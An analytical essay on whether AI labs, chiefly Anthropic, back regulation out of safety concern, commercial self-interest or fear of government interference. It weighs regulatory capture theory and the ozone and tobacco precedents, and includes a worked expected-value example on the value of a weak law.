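Commercial self-interest could explain much of what the labs have done, but critics' most common charge, that Anthropic wants rules only large companies can afford, fits its record poorly. The main laws it has backed exempt small companies from most of their duties, and its own proposals have stopped short of licensing, the classic way to keep newcomers out. A wish to stop anyone from shutting down its models explains more of the record, especially the weak parts of its October draft bill.

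### How an industry can gain from regulation

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. People usually trace the idea to the economist George Stigler, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article never used the phrase. In that 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought established companies usually prefer protection from new competitors to subsidies, because subsidies attract rivals who take a share. By then, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let a single new major carrier start since 1938.

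Stigler also had a way of telling private motives from public ones. In the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks, every state limited how much a truck could weigh. States with good roads had looser limits, which makes sense if the aim was to protect the roads. But limits were also looser where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks, which concern for the roads doesn't explain. Together with the number of trucks on farms, these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits on four-wheeled trucks. Separating an AI lab's possible motives means looking for similar details that only one motive would predict.

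*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) described how a company can gain by making business more expensive for its competitors. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987), by the same authors, showed that this has advantages over selling at a loss to drive a rival out, since it can pay even if the rival stays in the market. A regulation can raise rivals' costs in this way if one company can comply cheaply and others can't. Most of the early research concerned costs that grow with output. Audits and paperwork are mostly fixed costs, but *Raising rivals fixed costs* (Hviid and Olczak) found a range in which raising fixed costs pays too.

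The economist Bruce Yandle argued in 1983 that moral and commercial lobbies often want the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it on principle, and bootleggers gained because the legal shops were closed. Critics of the AI labs compare safety campaigners to the Baptists and the companies to the bootleggers, but a single company could easily have both motives.

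Regulatory capture can also produce weak rules or no rules at all. Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of how AI companies influence policy. The experts mostly described companies setting the agenda, lobbying and shaping academic research. They worried about both a lack of regulation and regulation that favoured the wrong goals.

Stigler probably overclaimed, which a retrospective on ProMarket lists first among his article's weaknesses. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman holds that a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms. Drug trials are an example, because big companies can afford them far more easily than small ones.

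### What Sacks and Ferguson allege

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and now a co-chair of his science council, has made the charge most often. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The following August he called Hassabis's proposed standards body a "DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licences (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). He expected developers to wait in line for tests while China pulled ahead.

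He was more specific in his reply to Amodei's essay of 30 November, writing that the proposed duties were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly ones that anyone can download and alter.

Sacks also asked why the leading labs needed a law at all. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes a September post in which he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves, since their two companies were the frontier. He thought they already had commercial reasons to do so, because customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could bring enormous lawsuits. This is a fair challenge to a company that asks for rules and does nothing in the meantime. Anthropic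 has since delayed some training. But a voluntary slowdown by one lab doesn't bind the others, and Google, Meta and xAI would have strong reason to catch up.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected mainly to Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", he told an audience in Washington, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A moat is business slang for whatever protects a company from competitors. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, the Indian Express reported in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He had cited Stigler a year earlier in a speech published by the FTC (2025). In August 2026 he had also called competition among AI developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed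 to be falling (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). If he was right, the leading developers would have more reason to want protection from competitors.

Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies were seeking a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI's Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, agreed that the law already allows real safety cooperation. But a pessimist wants rivals to agree on how fast they develop new products, which looks much like a cartel. A statutory speed limit would avoid this problem because companies would be obeying the law, not making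 a deal with their rivals.

Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky co-founded before he joined Anthropic. That connection is a good reason for the government to choose and pay some evaluators itself, though it doesn't show that METR's findings are biased.

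### Do the rules cover only the largest developers?

Amodei answered this charge in a post on X in August 2026. He said Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. His examples were SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and SB 1047's lower, cost-based threshold, which Anthropic had thought too low. He overstated slightly in saying that SB 53 completely exempts companies below its threshold, since smaller companies that train frontier models still have a few duties, but its main burdens do fall on large companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), also aimed their proposal at five to ten firms, so labs aren't the only ones to suggest this kind of targeting.

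Hot Air replies that Anthropic's draft bill defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 operations, about 1% of what current frontier models use. That definition would cover many more models. But The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that Anthropic's June framework also set a minimum for AI revenue or research spending. The criticism holds only if the draft bill dropped that minimum.

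The fixed-cost argument is stronger for medium-sized companies than for startups. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. A company that just reaches the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 1% of its revenue on compliance, while Anthropic would spend about 0.01% at its 2026 rate of revenue. A startup below the threshold would spend little or nothing, though it might hesitate to cross it.

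Stigler's work also gives a reason not to read too much into the exemptions. When the US government restricted oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. He thought politics usually works this way, because small firms have more influence over legislators than over markets. So an exemption for startups may simply be needed to get a bill passed.

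### Three explanations compared

A lab that sincerely wants safety would ask for whatever it thinks reduces the danger. One protecting its market position would want rules that cost its rivals more than itself. A lab that mainly fears interference would accept mild, predictable rules and try to keep officials and judges from stopping its work. These motives lead to different requests:

| Subject | Sincere safety advocacy | Protecting market position | Fear of interference | What Anthropic did |
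| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company size | Start duties where models become dangerous | Catch growing rivals | Little preference | Backed high revenue lines |
| Open models | Test the dangerous ones | Burden even weak ones | Little preference | Backed tests for those near the frontier |
| Liability | Keep it alongside other rules | Replace it with audits | Prefer it to control by officials | Asked for it in 2024 and opposed a shield in Illinois |
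| Shutdown powers | Let officials act fast, with review afterwards | Make newcomers wait for approval | Require a judge and strong proof | Required a judge and strong proof |
| Internal work | Cover it, since self-improvement happens there | Cover it if rivals lose more | Keep outsiders away | Admitted evaluators, accepted a court power and proposed a speed limit in an essay |

Anthropic's position on liability is the best evidence against the commercial explanation. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that a dominant lab would prefer audits to lawsuits, because audits have a fixed cost while damages grow with the harm a product does. The columnist complains that Amodei's September essay left liability out. But in April Anthropic had opposed the Illinois liability shield that OpenAI supported, so by the columnist's own reasoning, the charge of self-interest fits OpenAI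 better.

Open models are much less helpful for telling the motives apart. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so nobody can recall every copy of a model that turns out to be dangerous. That is a good safety reason to test them before release. thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that no bill can both guarantee anyone's right to publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. But open models also threaten Anthropic's prices, and Hot Air says Chinese ones are up to 30 times cheaper. Amodei's position that testing should begin when an open model gets close to the frontier could reflect concern about either safety or competition.

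The October draft is the best evidence for fear of interference. It would make the government rule out every alternative before a judge could suspend a model, which a company that only wanted safety probably wouldn't ask for. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, takes the danger of political abuse seriously but thinks the company put its business interests first. Fear of the president does not explain the limits on state courts, but a wish to keep anyone from stopping the company's models would explain those too.

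The proposed speed limit on self-improvement is harder to explain by commercial self-interest, because it restricts the most valuable internal work a lab does. It could still protect the leader, depending on which companies have to wait. Suppose Anthropic is 90 days ahead of a rival and the waiting period is 30 days. If only the first company to reach a new level of capability has to wait, the lead shrinks to 60 days. If every company that reaches that level has to wait, the rival is delayed by 30 days too, and the lead returns to 90. Amodei wrote in August that he would slow the very best models without constraining those catching up. His November outline doesn't make clear which companies would have to wait, so the wording of a future bill would help show whether the limit protects the leader.

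Hassabis's plan fits the self-interest explanation better than anything Anthropic has drafted. Its later stage would give an industry-funded body the kind of control over market entry that Stigler described. Amodei said in August that he supported the idea.

Several other parts of the record fit all three explanations. A sincere lab would want SB 53 to stop companies from abandoning their safeguards, a dominant one would want rivals to do the same paperwork, and a nervous one would prefer it to a stricter law. Voluntary safety work is ambiguous as well. Amodei says he asks new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He means this to spread good practice, but it also implies that being careful helps Anthropic hire.

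The people involved may still be sincere. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. But sincere people can write a self-serving bill, especially when they believe their company's success is good for the world.

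### What the dispute with Trump's administration cost

The national security blacklisting that followed Anthropic's refusal of certain military uses was due to take effect later in 2026. Reuters reported that by June the dispute was showing signs of easing in parts of the government.

Two further interventions hurt the company. In the spring the White House stopped it from giving more customers access to Mythos, according to thezvi in *AI #167*. The June export order then took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for more than two weeks. Officials had telephoned Amodei about the weakness Amazon found, and they complained that he didn't take it seriously enough (thezvi, in *AI #173*). He had tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down. Anthropic then flew staff to Washington to negotiate. The earlier quarrel may have made officials less patient, but they gave a security reason for the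 order, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole loss to Anthropic's principles.

Anthropic could afford these losses. Its annualised revenue had reached $44 billion by May, and the company was considering raising money at a valuation above $900 billion.

The refusal shows that Anthropic will give up business and official goodwill over some principles. It also makes the market explanation less likely, since a company hoping the government would shield it from competitors would be foolish to antagonize that government. But it is only indirect evidence about safety rules. Anthropic was limiting what one customer could do with finished models, while a strong safety law would limit what Anthropic could train, and a company could accept the first limit but fight the second. Refusing the Pentagon also asserted independence from the state, which is what someone who feared state interference would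 do. Anthropic's continued support for a legal blocking power after the June order is more relevant, though it wanted that power to come with strong protections for developers.

### When motive matters to a pessimist

Someone who expects alignment to fail needn't worry much about companies that support regulation out of self-interest. If a law gives an agency the power to stop frontier training, it doesn't matter much whether Anthropic backed it out of fear for humanity or to hurt Meta. Regulation that favours incumbents might even remove some competitors from the race. But regulatory capture protects the companies already in the market. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out for decades while the existing ones continued to fly.

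Motive matters more for predicting what a lab will do next. A company protecting its position should support a speed limit while it is ahead and lose interest if it falls behind. A company that fears interference should resist emergency powers under any president, though it might accept an agency order that expired within days unless a judge renewed it. A sincere lab should keep asking for strong powers even when it could lose by them. It should also be willing to put the speed limit into a bill, with a standard of proof that officials could meet.

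Anthropic gave up money and goodwill in the dispute over military use, but that is weak evidence of how it would respond to a rule against training. Its defence of liability looks better than OpenAI's record, but the shutdown clause in its draft looks like self-protection.

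## Does a cautious lab's support make strong regulation more or less likely?

A cautious lab's support probably makes mild regulation more likely. Whether it also makes strong regulation more likely depends mostly on how easily governments can tighten the mild law later. For example, the chemical company DuPont backed a limited treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and within three years governments had agreed to phase those chemicals out. But tobacco companies accepted a mild labelling law in 1965 that kept American states from restricting cigarette advertising for 44 years.

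### How support can help

A bill is more likely to pass when the industry disagrees about it. Legislators will find it harder to believe that safety rules would ruin AI companies if one of the largest says it can accept them. Amodei made roughly this argument for SB 53. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025), he said Anthropic already tested its models and disclosed the results while making a profit and growing fast, so other large companies could do the same.

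Wiener was grateful for Anthropic's endorsement, but he attributed the industry's softer line to the bill's content. He told Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, that some large labs didn't support SB 53 but were not "at war with it" as they had been with SB 1047. This didn't surprise him, because SB 1047 was mostly about liability and SB 53 was mostly about transparency. If he is right, Anthropic's support mattered less than the change to a milder bill.

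The Illinois bill's audit requirement is the best evidence that labs helped a stronger rule survive, but the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, gave another reason for keeping it. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that lawmakers checked whether anyone could do the audits and found that small specialist firms and international accounting firms could. The two labs' support may still have helped.

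Legislators also need help from people who understand the technology, and many of those people work at labs. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast interview, Wiener says SB 1047 began when people from AI labs and some startup founders asked to talk to him about safety. Over several dinners, they told him they worried about relying on companies' non-binding promises. The lab employees were not acting for their employers, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all later criticised the bill.

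A mild law can also give other legislators something to build on. Utah's failed bill of early 2026 would have required safety plans and incident reports. By December, after Illinois had made audits compulsory, Utah lawmakers were considering the same requirement, Fiefia said at the debate Keith covered. He thought public support for mandatory audits was strong. According to Dougherty, lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a requirement can affect the whole country once a few states adopt it.

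### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, then spent most of the next decade resisting limits (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997).

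British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont's scientists then concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and in September 1986 the company endorsed international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe call this the critical moment in the dispute. The industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years, which made it much harder to argue that a phase-out was impossible.

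But DuPont's officials preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required countries to halve CFC production by 2000, partly because its officials preferred it to a stricter American law.

DuPont had helped start a process it could not control, and the rules then became much tougher. New measurements strengthened the case that chlorine was destroying ozone, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, the company urged countries to ratify the protocol quickly and to use its review process to consider further steps. In June 1990 governments agreed on a complete phase-out by 2000, and the United States later moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995. Congress also taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and, over DuPont's objections,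 voted for an eventual ban on the most widely used substitute.

A pessimist can't rely too much on this precedent, because DuPont had something else to sell. Its main CFCs were no longer very profitable, and it expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. A frontier lab has no such replacement for its next model. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that climate policy would go as smoothly, because the costs would fall more heavily on particular industries. The costs of halting frontier AI would also fall mainly on a handful of companies.

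DuPont also acted under pressure. Its environmental manager and the director of the industry's lobby group both thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry moved first. *Du Pont*, a case study hostile to the company, says that in 1987 DuPont was still telling Congress there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". DuPont's support was useful partly because environmental groups and regulators kept asking for much more than DuPont wanted.

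### How support can hurt

When the most cautious lab says a law is about right, people who want a stricter one can look unreasonable. Amodei told KQED that SB 53 struck a good balance, though he thought it could go further. After Anthropic's October draft leaked, thezvi worried that it would serve as a "template or anchor" for a compromise he no longer considered acceptable.

It is hard to show that a lab's opinion has limited what legislators ask for. SB 53 was mild mainly because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. Wiener started the new bill with what he considered the two least controversial parts of the old one, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, and waited for the governor's experts before adding more. Voters don't seem to have demanded this caution. In an interview with Frazier and colleagues, Wiener said that polls, including one that supporters and opponents ran together,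 had put support for SB 1047 at nearly 80%, though Frazier doubted that polls about AI mean much.

Mild rules may also make people feel safer than they are. At the signing of the Illinois law, Didech said governments build safeguards "so everyday people can trust that these technologies are safe", Dougherty reports. A pessimist would say people should not trust these technologies yet. Some parts of these laws sound stronger than they are. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that lawmakers heavily edited SB 53's whistleblower protections after opponents objected to early drafts. A voter who hears only that California protects AI whistleblowers might think the state has dealt with the problem.

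*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on this kind of reassurance with voters, activists and government officials. When companies voluntarily adopted modest environmental measures, all three groups became less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. This suggests that the voluntary White House accord that six leading companies signed in September 2026 is a greater threat to strict regulation than one lab's safety policy.

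But the experiments tested voluntary programmes, not a company's support for a law. The accord also does not seem to have calmed American voters much. Five weeks after the accord, a majority in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

Reassurance can also delay a law without preventing it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a theoretical model in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Such delays matter more if superintelligence is only a few years away, because the law could then come too late.

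### What tobacco companies got from regulation

Tobacco is the clearest case of a mild law using up political will. In 1963, when the US Surgeon General was about to report on the dangers of smoking, a tobacco company's public relations director wrote that many people thought the industry was in a "grave crisis" (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, *Compromise or Capitulation?*, 2009). Congress responded to the report in 1965 by requiring warning labels on cigarette packets, but the same law stopped states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising. The labels also gave the companies a defence when sick smokers sued them. In 2009 the United States still had the weakest warnings in the world, according to the same paper.

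In 1970 health advocates made another compromise, which took cigarette advertisements off television and radio. Broadcasters then no longer had to carry free anti-smoking messages, which had been influencing people more than the advertisements had.

Later, Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, asked for regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone's study of its internal documents, found that the company's poor image was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. The study also found that the company hoped regulation would make it look responsible and help it in lawsuits. According to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation* (2005), the company also ran polls that contrasted two extreme options, to make the public appear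 to support its position.

Congress passed the FDA law in June 2009. The law gave the agency real powers, including the power to make companies reduce nicotine, and let states regulate tobacco marketing again. But the FDA could not ban cigarettes or require zero nicotine, and states could no longer set most standards for the product itself.

Glantz and colleagues complained that the bill's supporters had negotiated its terms years earlier, when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and had not used the 2008 election to get more. thezvi made a similar complaint about the timing of Anthropic's draft.

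The comparison with tobacco is unfair to Anthropic in one important way, because tobacco companies lied for decades about the danger of their products, whereas Amodei tells the public that his might be catastrophic. Anthropic's support for regulation is therefore less likely to reassure people than a tobacco company's.

Glantz and colleagues were also writing only weeks after the 2009 law passed, so their fears about it were predictions. The history they recount is more useful. They count only one unequivocal public health victory over the tobacco industry in Congress, the ban on smoking on flights, which the industry vehemently opposed.

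The laws that became stricter had fewer barriers to further action:

| Law or bill | Could governments go further? | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes, the treaty had a review process and countries could move faster by themselves | Governments agreed on a full phase-out in 1990 |
| Cigarette labelling law, 1965 | States and cities could not restrict advertising | Congress removed that barrier in 2009 |
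| SB 53, 2025 | Yes, California and other states could pass stricter laws | Illinois added audits, but New York's governor used SB 53 to replace a stronger bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | States could not add duties on disclosure, auditing or incident reporting | Congress had not passed it by early December |

### A worked example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Congress would pass a weak law with probability 20% and a strong one with probability 5% without a cautious lab's support. With the lab's support, the chance of a weak law rises to 50%, but the chance of a strong one falls to 4% because some legislators settle for the weak one. In this example, a strong law is worth 1, no law 0 and a weak law *v*.

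- Without support, the expected value is 0.05 + 0.20*v*.
- With support, it is 0.04 + 0.50*v*.

Support therefore helps if 0.30*v* is greater than 0.01, which only requires a weak law to be more than about a thirtieth as good as a strong one (*v* > 0.03).

Suppose the weak law also blocks stronger ones, for example through preemption, so that the chance of a strong law with the lab's support is 1% instead of 4%. The expected value with support becomes 0.01 + 0.50*v*, and *v* has to be more than about 0.13 for support to be the better choice.

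Both results assume that the lab's support makes a big difference to the weak law. If it raises the chance of that law only from 20% to 25%, *v* has to be much higher:

| Chance of a strong law with support | Support raises the chance of a weak law to 50% | Support raises it only to 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | *v* above 0.03 | *v* above 0.20 |
| 1% | *v* above 0.13 | *v* above 0.80 |

SB 53 probably belongs nearer the right-hand column, because California's legislature had already passed a tougher bill by a similar margin. A lab's support helps most when a useful bill would otherwise fail, and least when a law would pass anyway and the lab's terms make that law harder to strengthen.

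### Why pessimists disagree about the value of a weak law

Someone who thinks alignment might succeed can value a disclosure law for the accidents it prevents. A pessimist who expects alignment to fail gives preventing those accidents little weight, because a law that still lets companies build an uncontrollable system only delays the disaster. For that pessimist, *v* is mostly how much the weak law raises the chance of getting a strong one in time. If it raises that chance by five percentage points, *v* is about 0.05, which justifies support only in the top left cell of the table.

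The value of a weak law depends heavily on whether there is time to strengthen it. The Montreal Protocol became a full phase-out in less than three years, which might be fast enough for AI. But if states had to wait 44 years to go further, as they did with cigarette advertising, a weak law would be almost worthless to a pessimist.

*v* also depends on what the law contains. A chip register, which any halt would need, might be worth much more than published safety plans. ControlAI, which is wary of half-measures, would probably put *v* lower than the MIRI team would.

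Some pessimists think *v* can be zero or negative. In his first post about the leak, thezvi wrote of Anthropic's October draft that it was "not obvious this makes us safer than doing nothing". If *v* is negative, making the weak law more likely can only do harm.

Carlsmith, who shares much of the pessimists' fear, argues that a frontier lab can help bring about good rules. This is probably the best defence of Anthropic's lobbying from someone with that fear. Bullock criticised the October draft but still found it encouraging that a frontier lab had "come this far". He expected more ambitious bills in the following months and hoped Anthropic would support them.

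thezvi's reply is that public opinion and the balance of power in Congress had shifted so far by October that safety advocates no longer needed the compromise. He points out that letting a court stop a lab's internal use of a model would once have been a complete non-starter, but became possible after the Hugging Face break-in. That is good evidence that a public accident changed what legislators would consider. A lab's support is more valuable when few legislators care about AI safety than when many already want a strong law.

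### Have supporters or employees changed a lab's position?

People who back a cautious lab may also hope to influence its policies. The clearest sign of outside influence came after the October draft leaked. thezvi published his criticism quickly, partly so that Anthropic employees could look into the bill and ask questions. He reports that within days, Cimino had promised to revise the preemption wording and said that Anthropic would explore ways for the government to adjust the pace of the whole industry.

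On 30 November Amodei proposed a way to do that and accepted a federal floor. But Democrats had won Congress in the meantime, which gave Anthropic another reason to change its position. Nothing public shows that employees influenced the decision.

Employees were more visible in September. Some had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and NDTV reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, warning that AI could kill all humans. Amodei's first essay on pacing came soon afterwards and linked to the letter. But the summer's events may well have worried both him and the employees, so it is hard to tell how much the employees influenced him.

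Employees had less success in swaying their employers on SB 1047. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that tech workers supported the bill more strongly than the general public did, and that people from AI labs thanked him in the street for his work. OpenAI still opposed the bill, and Anthropic never endorsed it.

DuPont's scientists had more influence. In 1988 senior managers took less than a week to accept the scientists' advice to stop making CFCs. But Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the managers had already decided the company's future lay in substitutes and knew that regulators would soon speed up the phase-out. Advice to stop frontier training would not suit an AI lab's commercial plans in the way this advice suited DuPont's.

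People who back Anthropic as the lesser evil also have a weak bargaining position. If they will support it as long as it is safer than OpenAI, it only has to stay slightly safer. They can't credibly threaten to withdraw their support if they believe doing so would help a worse lab. Critics can push harder because, even if they would rather see Anthropic ahead of its rivals, they can still ask legislators to reject Anthropic's bill.
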